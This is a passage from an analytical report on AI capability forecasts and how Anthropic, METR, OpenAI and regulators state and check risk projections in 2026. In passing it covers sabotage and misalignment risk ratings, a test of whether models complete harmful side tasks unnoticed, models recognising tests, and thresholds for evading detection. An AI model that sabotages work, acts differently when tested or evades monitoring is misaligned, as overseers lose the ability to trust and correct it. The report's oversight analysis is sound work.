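| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

The median forecast was close on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. These forecasters mostly followed AI closely, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of the project's staff ranked near the top overall but did worst on questions where they had overestimated the pace of progress.

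### Does a straight line fit?

Since simple extrapolation did better than most people, the choice of trend line matters. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, compares eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks;
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon;
- an index of mathematics benchmarks;
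- an index from WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems.

The simplest candidate was a single straight line. Another used two lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for other models. A third allowed one bend where the data supported it. The other five (log-augmented, quadratic, power-law, exponential and hyperbolic) could steepen over time.

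Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data only, used it to predict the later scores, then added one more observation and repeated this. It ranked the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after the fitted data. This is a stricter test than checking how well each curve fits all the data, because a flexible curve can fit old data closely and still predict new scores badly.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The pair of lines predicted these best, with a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived and progress two to three times faster afterwards. The fourth, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained for. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning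 models, so a change would have been hard to detect.

A single trend line projects too low if progress has sped up and the faster pace continues. Suppose a score rises by 1 point a month for a year, then by 2.5 points a month for another year. A line fitted to both years rises by 1.75 points a month. It is already 4.5 points too low at the end of the data, and if the faster pace continues, it will be 9 points too low six months later. On METR's measure, fitting one line across both periods produces a doubling time that is too long.

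Epoch AI's comparison is better evidence that progress accelerated than that anyone could have predicted the acceleration. The analysts chose their curves after reasoning models had appeared, and nobody in 2023 would have known to draw a second line for those models. Several of the steepening curves also performed well, so the data do not establish the rate of growth, and curves that nearly agree for six months can be far apart after three years. The acceleration may also apply to fewer kinds of task than it appears to, since the three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and developers can train models on the results.

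### Why were so many forecasts too low?

Trend breaks explain much of the error. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024, while AI Digest's survey was still open. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that o3's 24% on FrontierMath immediately exceeded the median forecast that earlier respondents had given for the end of 2025. Those who answered after the announcement gave higher forecasts, which turned out to be somewhat too high.

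Caution also contributed. Todd writes that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. LEAP's panel may have been similarly cautious in spring 2026. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the experts' median forecast for the end of the year as 3.4 hours. Doubling every seven months, the long-run rate for METR's 50% horizon, would also give 3.4 hours, while the rate since 2023 would give 5.8. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

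This caution was reasonable. In spring 2026, Todd argued in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that a single model could not establish a new trend, because its result might be a fluke or come from one unusually large training run. He noted that Anthropic's benchmark index implied an 80% horizon of about six hours for Mythos. METR's measurement was half that. A forecaster who had treated the index as proof of a new trend would have erred in the other direction, by overestimating progress.

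Some forecasters made simpler mistakes. Todd says he hadn't appreciated that an early rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a later one from 10% to 20%. Epoch AI found that some respondents based their Cybench forecasts on the difficulty of the tasks instead of extending the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid reporting high cybersecurity scores for fear of scrutiny.

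There is less evidence that forecasters' incentives mattered. Company leaders benefit when investors expect rapid progress, which is consistent with their forecasts being too high. Other people may avoid bold forecasts for fear of ridicule. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the kind of progress in mathematics that later occurred, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his prediction "pure fantasy". But anonymous panellists' forecasts were also too low, even though they had little reputation to protect.

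### Limits of the record

There are far fewer independent tests than scored forecasts. AI Digest's respondents gave 906 usable intervals for only seven outcomes. Scores on the benchmarks tend to rise together, and reasoning models raised several at once, so many of the misses may reflect one unexpected development. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

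Forecasters also share sources. AI Digest gave every respondent a starting revenue of $4.7 billion, which was months out of date; the true figure was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew by a factor of 4.8. Even tripling from the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion, so the old figure explains a small part of the error and underestimated growth explains most of it.

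How accurate AI projections appear can depend on which forecasts are checked. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent public predictions. By September it had settled five, and only one had come true. The other four were too optimistic, including Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back after six years at 352 AI researchers' forecasts of 32 milestones and judged them "just right" overall. Todd's conclusion that almost everyone underestimated AI applies to the 18 months he examined and the measures he used.

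It applies less well to AI's effects on the economy. Most forecasters correctly expected no large change in employment or output by now. According to Asianet Newsable's *Sam Altman Admits Getting AI's Timeline Wrong*, OpenAI's chief executive has said that the industry was too ambitious about how quickly disruption would come. Naam finds that the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents complete with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Rapid revenue growth is evidence to the contrary, since customers are paying for something. Apart from OpenAI's simulations, almost no forecasts of safety performance have been scored, so the record mostly concerns capability.

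### Should the intervals be wider?

AI Digest's survey gives little reason to widen 80% intervals for benchmark forecasts made one year ahead. Across its five benchmarks, 81% of these intervals contained the outcome, compared with only 57.7% for revenue. If errors follow a bell curve, an 80% interval extends 1.28 standard deviations to each side of the centre and a 57.7% interval extends only 0.80, so the revenue intervals would have needed to be 1.6 times as wide. This figure comes from a single outcome, so it is an illustration and not a general correction factor.

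Todd's record is also too short to show how well calibrated he is. Three of his five outcomes fell within his intervals, and in both misses he forecast much slower progress than occurred. If these were 80% intervals and the questions were independent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get three or fewer right about one time in four.

Widening the range by a fixed amount would be wrong in any case, because a change in the rate of progress matters more the further ahead a projection goes. One can see this by starting with a model that has a 12-hour time horizon and comparing the long-run doubling time of seven months with a pace twice as fast. Reasoning models sped up progress by at least that much on three of Epoch AI's measures. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports a METR estimate of about the same size for Anthropic since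 October 2025.

| Time ahead | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.5 months | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 22 hours | 39 hours | 1.8 |
| 12 months | 39 hours | 129 hours | 3.3 |
| 24 months | 129 hours | 1,390 hours | 10.8 |

The record supports including the faster pace in the upper part of the range, especially when a safety claim depends on capability staying low. The unchanged trend on WeirdML and the overestimate for Mythos are reasons not to move the whole range upwards. The range for a company's own delivery dates should extend towards later dates. Todd's rule of thumb would turn a promise of six months into a range of six to 18 months.

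## How do AI companies and their reviewers state the outlook today?

Anthropic states its outlook mainly as risk ratings in words, some with conditions. METR reviews those ratings and has also estimated how fast Anthropic's models are improving. OpenAI publishes measured success rates and a dated goal.

### When does a rating stop applying?

In a pilot risk report completed in October 2025, Anthropic (2025) concluded that Claude Opus 4 posed a "very low but not negligible" risk of contributing to a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions. Anthropic gave no probability because it did not think it understood the paths to harm well enough to agree on one.

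Anthropic expected to release new models soon, so it explained when the rating would extend to them. It listed 13 claims that the rating depended on and gave examples of what would cast doubt on each. Some of the examples include numbers:

- **Progress is gradual.** This comes into doubt if a new model goes through at least five times as many episodes of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as the previous model, or if its initial training brings gains worth a fivefold increase in computing power.
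- **The safety tests still work.** This comes into doubt if a new model's reasoning improves by as much as the best models improved in three months of early 2025.
- **People can see what the model does.** This comes into doubt if fewer than 25 technical staff have a meaningful view of its behaviour in a risky setting.

Anthropic then checked its newer models against these conditions. Opus 4.1 met them, so the rating covered it. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not, because Sonnet 4.5 was more capable and both models recognised tests more often. Anthropic had released both before it finished the report, so from the start the rating did not cover two of its newest models.

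Anthropic's February 2026 report covered four kinds of catastrophic risk. For sabotage by a model, it again listed 13 claims, with some changes. Under the pilot report, any "new concerning findings" from an audit of the model's goals and behaviour would have cast doubt on the rating, while the February report counted only "major" findings. Anthropic also dropped the condition that no other major AI developer uses Claude at scale, and wrote that it expected some to use Opus 4.6. It added a trigger score of 60% on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a harmful side task unnoticed.

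Conditions like these make a rating much easier to check, but the numerical limits have weaknesses. The fivefold limit compares each model with the one before it, so a series of fourfold increases would never reach it. The three-month limit catches gradual growth because it compares new models with Opus 4.6. But at twice the early-2025 pace, a new model would pass it in about six weeks, and Anthropic planned to publish risk reports only every three to six months. A trigger also only casts doubt on the rating until Anthropic investigates further, and the company did not promise to withdraw the rating.

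The February report had no such list for automated research and development (R&D). In its two-sentence "Looking forward" section, Anthropic promised to keep improving its tests and said it would need to write more comprehensive reports if it became less confident that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate R&D. The "Looking forward" entries in the report's summary table also describe what Anthropic plans or hopes to do, such as develop new tests, rather than what it expects future models to be able to do.

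In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assessed a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. The section titled "Observations that could change our risk assessment" lists no specific observations. Anthropic wrote only that it would probably redo the analysis for training runs that could plausibly change the result.

| Document | Rating | What would reopen the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot report, October 2025 | Very low but not negligible | Doubt about any of 13 listed claims |
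| February 2026, sabotage | Very low but not negligible | Doubt about any of 13 listed claims |
| February 2026, automated R&D | Very low | Any loss of confidence in the model's limits |
| April 2026, Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models | A training run that could plausibly change the result |

The April update gives more detail on what could go wrong. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, but rated it riskier than earlier models because it was more capable. A much more capable model with the same tendencies would probably be even riskier, so Anthropic concluded that it had to improve its safeguards faster to keep the risk low. It saw no fundamental barrier to this, but called success "far from guaranteed". It had also found errors in its own training, monitoring and security, and wrote that the same standard of rigour would not be enough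 for more capable models. Three days later, Anthropic revised the text to clarify that this outlook covered only failures like those already seen in Mythos Preview, not all future alignment risks.

### What does "low" tell a reader?

The next full report came out on 14 August 2026 and covered the period up to 15 July. Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" and cited recent cybersecurity incidents as a reason, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post, explains that Anthropic now had a formal model of misalignment risk but treated automated R&D and chemical and biological weapons less formally.

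Without numbers, the two labels do not show whether the risk has doubled or increased a hundredfold. The labels are also hard to compare over time, because Anthropic has changed what it rates. In February, the sabotage rating covered catastrophic outcomes and included harm from a model's innocent mistakes. The April rating excluded such mistakes and referred to "significantly harmful" outcomes instead of catastrophic ones.

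The labels also overlap. In February, Anthropic rated three of its four risks "very low", sometimes adding "but not negligible". It rated the fourth, new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Its summary called all four "low", so someone who read only that summary would have seen no change in August. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review for cybersecurity readers, describes the automated R&D rating as staying at "low", although the February report rated it "very low".

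Anthropic has published some numbers about these risks, but they are relative and don't show how large the risk was to begin with. In the pilot report, it estimated that automated monitoring of most internal use, with the power to block actions, could reduce the risk more than tenfold. In February, it defined the sabotage it was most concerned about as the kind that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by 50% or more.

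A rating can also rest on a false premise. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". The safeguards it listed included classifiers, programs that block dangerous answers in real time. The classifiers had not been running on contractors' conversations since May 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic fixed this only in April 2026, after it had issued the rating. It disclosed the problem in August and, according to ai.rud.is, changed the rating retroactively. The error concerned existing safeguards, which are much easier to check than a future model.

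### What did METR's reviews find?

METR's May 2026 review of the February report shows that a risk label can rest on little evidence. Anthropic had rated the risk from automated R&D "very low" because it believed Opus 4.6 was far from able to do all of the company's research. On one internal test, a score below 0.6 would have let Anthropic rule out that the model matched an entry-level researcher. That ability is still far short of replacing a whole research staff, but Opus 4.6 scored 0.613, so Anthropic could no longer use the test to rule out even the lesser ability.

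Anthropic also asked 16 members of its technical staff whether, with better tools, the model could probably replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none thought so. METR considered the survey weak evidence because of its small sample, its framing and its limited answer options. METR's earlier research had also shown that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Even if the 16 had been a random sample, up to about 17% of the staff could have held the opposite view (the 95% upper bound). METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no".

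METR's other main objection was that Anthropic considered only full automation, although AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree well before then. In the survey, staff estimated that the model made them 30% to 700% more productive, with a median of 100%, which hints at such a speedup.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating on the report's evidence alone. Later evidence persuaded it, including its own test results and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report and wrote a second review to cover the changes. In that review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

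In its October review, METR accepted the August misalignment rating as its best guess. It also relied mainly on the models' limited capabilities, so readers need to know how fast those capabilities are growing.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covers Anthropic's August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated R&D. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by then Anthropic had finished training two more models since July, codenamed Model 3 and Model 4. METR's agreement about the July models therefore did not establish how risky Anthropic's newest models were.

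METR had access to a private version of the August report, which was less definite than the public one. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR used figures in the private report to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

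Both phrases are consistent with an estimate of 1.97. But "not yet by a factor of 2" sounds like an upper bound, and the public wording left out Anthropic's own doubt about whether that bound held.

### METR's study of acceleration at Anthropic

METR published its study of acceleration at Anthropic on the same day as that review. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny, they held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to Anthropic's models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

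The benchmark estimate of 1.9 times the old rate (1.5 to 2.8) came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR judged overall that the pace had roughly doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025, but that the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. If the new pace lasts another year, the models would gain as much in that year as they used to in 24 months, or in about 16 to 36 months across METR's wider range.

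The wider range allows for doubts that the confidence interval leaves out. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, describes several. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. The estimate could also be too low if AI takes over more research tasks and speeds up progress further.

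When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was only 1.4. METR offered two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is an artefact. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

The result also depends on models that the public cannot use. In the weeks before the study, Anthropic had estimated in its documentation a speed-up of at least 1.5 for Opus 5.5 and then 1.7 for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher than 1.7 because it included newer, unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi points out that someone who looks only at public models can still argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and that its pace has not changed lastingly. The unreleased models make that argument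 much harder to defend.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but considered this number very uncertain. Staff mostly used the models as assistants, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

In informal polls, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into them and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

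The polls are unreliable, but they allow a rough check of a projection that Anthropic made in April. Anthropic estimated that AI would have to boost productivity about ten times as much as it then did before overall progress doubled. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* took this to mean a productivity gain of about 40 times. The author was very sceptical, and expected such a large gain to make progress much more than twice as fast. Six months later, when staff reported a gain of 12 times, METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled. If AI caused 80% of that acceleration, AI alone had made progress about 1.8 times as fast. This suggests that the April estimate was too reassuring.

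Anthropic also missed the change in pace at first. In February, its best estimate, made with low confidence, was that progress had been fairly steady for about a year. METR dates the acceleration to October 2025, four months before that estimate.

METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this conclusion, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the study. The finding is not a forecast that the faster pace will last, because METR gave no probability and may have missed an obstacle. An example of a forecast that could be scored is "a 70% chance that Anthropic's scores rise at least 1.5 times as fast as the old rate until November 2027" (invented figures).

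METR's study supports a faster recent pace of progress on well-specified tasks, but it does not establish how much more progress full automation would require. Readers can easily draw a stronger conclusion from such a finding. thezvi wrote that a naive extrapolation put fully self-improving AI less than a year away.

### Who can check the evidence?

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but not METR's highest-level conclusions. METR could disclose whether its findings depended on the missing material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

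Both sides acknowledged a drawback, and METR conceded that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure how to read it. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's team partly disagreed. An outside expert with the same data might therefore have reached a different conclusion.

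Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision, though it was still weighing the pros and cons. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against its safety policy.

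The safety argument is plausible because a method that speeds up research at one company could do the same at another. But Anthropic also has a commercial interest in secrecy, which protects its lead over competitors, and the company was about to sell shares to the public. Outsiders cannot tell which reason applies to which redaction.

The redactions affect some of METR's conclusions more than others. Readers can see the interval around the 1.9 estimate and how much the estimate changes under other methods, but they have much less information for judging the claim about bottlenecks. According to thezvi, Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis, which is also the part that matters most for the coming year.

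### OpenAI's dated goal

OpenAI's goal is to build an AI researcher that can advance work on deep learning and alignment by March 2028. The Indian Express quotes the company as saying it is "making strong progress" towards this. The date makes the goal easier to check than a label such as "low", if OpenAI defines in advance what would count as meeting it. But a goal is not a forecast, because a company can set one that it has only a small chance of reaching. OpenAI's statement does not indicate how likely the company considers success.

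OpenAI's *Research acceleration* posts give measured success rates of 23% in March 2026 and 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours. If the odds of success keep growing at the same pace, the success rate would reach about 92% by March 2028. It would still apply only to tasks that take a person an afternoon, while a research project can last for months and involves choosing the right questions.

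In a safety assessment, the adverse case is that OpenAI meets its goal. In February, Anthropic rated the risk from automated R&D "very low" because its model was far from able to do its researchers' work. That argument might not hold for an AI system that met OpenAI's goal.

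## What do laws and codes require of forward-looking claims?

Anthropic and OpenAI mostly choose how to word their claims about the future, but some rules now constrain them. Under the European Union's code, developers should estimate when their models will become more dangerous. American law mostly lets them stay silent about the future, but penalises some misleading statements.

### Estimates under the EU Code of Practice

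The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly the most advanced models on the market. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, is a voluntary way to meet those duties. The people who led the work on its safety chapter state in the Future of Life Institute's online edition, *Safety & Security Chapter*, that they assumed about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to these duties. On 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's duties. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Under the Act, a provider that gives misleading information in reply risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

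A provider that follows the Code writes a framework that divides each major risk into tiers, based mainly on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. Under Measure 1.1(2)(c), the provider then estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys or forecasts made with other providers. It must justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties.

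The estimate is more useful if the provider defines the tier precisely. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, includes a tier for models that can complete realistic machine-learning projects of at least eight hours with 50% reliability. Suppose a provider's best model had a time horizon of 2.7 hours in November 2025, like GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its horizon would have to double 1.57 times to reach eight hours, which would take about six months at the faster of METR's two rates and 11 months at the slower one. The provider could therefore write "between May and October 2026, if the trend continues and test results carry over to realistic projects". The assumption that test results carry over is doubtful, but the AI Office could question it because the provider has stated it.

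The Code sets no minimum precision for these estimates and does not explicitly require providers to report how accurate their earlier estimates were. Each provider also defines its own tiers, so two companies' estimated dates may refer to different capabilities.

### Safety margins and expiry conditions

When a provider decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must include a safety margin that accounts for possible changes in the sources of risk, errors in the assessment, and failures of the safeguards. The Code's examples include capability gains after the assessment, tests that miss some of a model's abilities, and the historical accuracy of similar assessments.

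The last example gives a provider a reason to track how accurate its predictions turn out to be. Suppose its predictions have the same errors as those from OpenAI's simulated conversations, typically a factor of 1.5 and at worst a factor of 21. Using invented figures, say it predicts 10 harmful responses per million and considers up to 100 acceptable. If the prediction is too low, the true rate would be 15 with the typical error and 210 with the worst. The Code does not specify which error the margin should cover, so the provider has to choose and justify its choice.

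Before releasing a model, the provider sends the AI Office a model report. The report has to explain why the risks are acceptable and state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. If one of those conditions occurs, the provider has to update the report. Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage had a similar list of conditions, but the Code covers every systemic risk a provider identifies.

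The model report also includes a six-month outlook, in which the provider describes in general terms how it intends to develop the model further, how future versions may differ in capabilities and tendencies, and what new safeguards it plans. The outlook is closer to a statement of plans than to a forecast, since the Code does not require probabilities. According to one of the Code's recitals, the AI Office will understand information about future developments as subject to change, which should make providers less afraid of being wrong.

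These provisions still allow vague language. A provider may describe the size of a risk in a single word, such as "moderate", so Anthropic's "low" would be an acceptable format.

### Pooled forecasts

Companies may not want to reveal when they expect a breakthrough. In March 2026, the Signatory Taskforce, in which the AI Office meets companies that have signed the Code, discussed pooling the companies' forecasts anonymously. The taskforce met again on 17 July. Neither CADE Project's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) nor the German report *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026) mentions a decision on pooling forecasts.

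Pooling companies' forecasts would protect commercial secrets and might make the companies more candid. But an average forecast can mislead a government that needs to know when the first company will reach a dangerous tier. If each of five companies has a 20% chance of reaching it within six months, the average is 20%. The chance that at least one reaches it is 67% if their progress is independent, and 20% only if they all succeed or fail together. Pooled forecasts would be more useful if they included the earliest dates, or a joint estimate of when the first company will reach the tier, alongside the average.

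Participants at the July meeting discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, under which a provider may consider advancing its models' capabilities because competitors are deploying potentially unsafe systems. The AI Office wants providers to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. The clauses matter for projections because a provider's plan to have certain protections ready before its models reach the next tier may depend on what its competitors do.

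### Do published frameworks contain the estimates?

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's public summary of its framework for the EU, gives no dates or probabilities for reaching higher tiers. This omission does not show that OpenAI has broken the Code, because providers have to give the unredacted framework only to the AI Office. They have to publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information from it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI has estimated when it will reach higher tiers, or whether any such estimates were accurate.

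OpenAI commits to documenting the "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold", but the summary lists no such conditions for any particular model. The summary is more specific about safety margins. OpenAI treats a one-off test of a model's abilities as a lower bound, and it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. These practices guard against underestimating a model, although OpenAI does not say how large the margin is.

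A predicted date for reaching a tier would be hard to check because the tiers are vague. A model reaches OpenAI's second tier for loss of control when its impact is "broadly equivalent" to that of an expert carrying out complex, sustained tasks and it can reliably evade detection. Reasonable people could disagree by a year or more about when a model met that description. For harmful manipulation, the summary gives no tiers and calls OpenAI's approach exploratory, although the Code requires tiers for that risk.

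A small difference in wording could also reduce how often OpenAI updates its reports. The Code lets a provider skip the six-monthly update for its most capable models if their capabilities, tendencies and means of acting "have not changed". OpenAI's version applies if the capabilities "have not materially changed", which leaves the company to judge what is material.

Like OpenAI, other AI companies use vague terms. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition. Without such a condition, a provider cannot give a meaningful date for when a threshold will be crossed.

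### Three state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does not require developers to make predictions. It does require them to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, which Anthropic, which endorsed the law, describes as a key requirement. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and the largest developers must include summaries of their risk assessments and of any outside evaluators' involvement. Developers may redact trade secrets but must describe the kind of information they removed and why.

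The law also prohibits a developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its frontier models or about how it manages that risk. Statements are exempt if they were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances, so sincere belief is not enough if the developer had no reasonable basis for it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

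Under the exception, a developer does not break the law merely because its projection turns out to be wrong. Suppose it wrote "we expect our models to stay below this threshold until June" after a competent analysis, and a model crossed the threshold in April. It would have a good defence, but a much weaker one if its own researchers had already told it to expect April. A vaguer projection, such as "we expect the risk to remain low", would be very hard for the attorney general to prove false.

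Safeguards are easier to check. Anthropic rated a weapons risk while its filters were not running on contractors' conversations. To apply the exception to a case like that, a court would have to consider whether the developer believed the filters were running and whether that belief was reasonable without checking.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. The New York law will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article by the trade publication The Paypers. California allows 15 days for most incidents. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls SB 315 the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in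 2028.

An auditor can check whether a company followed its own framework and whether a safeguard was running, but a projection is harder to audit because the outcome is still unknown. The auditor could repeat the calculation and compare earlier projections with results, but only if the company had written down its figures and assumptions. None of the three laws requires the company to produce a dated estimate like the EU's.

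### Forward-looking statements to investors

US securities law has dealt with corporate projections for much longer. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a "safe harbor" that protects companies from private lawsuits over forward-looking statements, such as revenue projections and plans for products. A company can qualify in either of two ways:

- It identifies the statement as forward-looking and adds meaningful cautions, which name important factors that could make the outcome differ.
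- The investors who sue fail to prove that the company knew the statement was false or misleading.

The protection can cover forecasts, such as "our next model will double our revenue", but not claims about the present, such as "our safeguards cover every user". The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government regulator, can still bring a case over a protected statement.

The safe harbor also excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering (IPO), when a company first sells shares to the public. Investors at that point have no record of forecasts the company made as a public company, so they are less able to spot an unreliable one. The exclusion covers Anthropic's 2026 S-1, the registration statement for its November IPO, so any projections in it lacked the statutory protection, however many cautions accompanied them. Those cautions could still help in court. Under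 "bespeaks caution", a similar rule that judges developed before 1995, specific warnings can keep a projection from being misleading.

Investors who sue over a false or misleading registration statement do not have to show that the company intended to deceive them. Their damages cannot exceed the offering price, which in Anthropic's case was about $81 billion for all the shares in the base offering, according to the Associated Press. They could recover that much only if the shares became worthless and the misstatement caused the whole loss. Even a small fraction of that amount would far exceed a $1 million penalty under SB 53.

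A projection can carry legal risk even when it is phrased as an opinion. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement can still mislead if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. The court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. By the same reasoning, "we believe our next model will be safe" could mislead investors if the company had run no relevant tests, or if its own test results suggested otherwise.

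### Does liability produce useful projections?

Evidence from other industries suggests that liability discourages companies from making forecasts but improves their warnings. Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson studied 523 technology and pharmaceutical companies and found in 2001 that they issued more sales and earnings forecasts after the safe harbor took effect, which suggests that fear of lawsuits had deterred some of them. Nelson and Adam Pritchard later found that companies at greater risk of being sued listed more risk factors, updated them more and wrote them more readably.

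But companies can sometimes avoid liability even when their cautions are boilerplate. In *Slayton v. American Express* (2010), the company had said it expected its losses on risky bonds to fall. A federal appeals court found the accompanying cautions too vague to be meaningful, and noted that they had stayed the same while the problem changed. American Express still won, because the investors had not adequately alleged that it knew the statement was false. This second route into the safe harbor weakens the incentive to write meaningful cautions, which the first route requires.

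An AI developer may reduce its legal risk by replacing "a 30% chance by June" with "risks may increase as capabilities advance". The second statement is almost impossible to disprove and almost useless to a reader. Penalties for misleading statements can't fix this alone, because a developer can avoid them by giving less detail. A duty to make a specific estimate, combined with protection for honest errors, would address both the vagueness and the legal risk that encourages it. The EU Code comes closest to this, but mostly keeps the results from the public. SB 53 protects honest errors but doesn't require an estimate.

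### Reporting standards

Voluntary standards for reporting tests are more precise about uncertainty than the laws. STREAM, a 2025 standard by McCaslin and colleagues for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, recommends that developers report confidence intervals and the number of test runs. It also recommends that they state which results would have overturned their conclusion, how much further training or better elicitation might improve performance, and whether people inside the company disagreed about the findings. Readers could use this information to judge how soon a reassuring result might become outdated.

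*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider range of questions the benchmark represents. A developer that projects performance beyond the benchmark needs the second figure, which usually has a wider uncertainty interval.

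## Which ways of showing uncertainty do readers understand?

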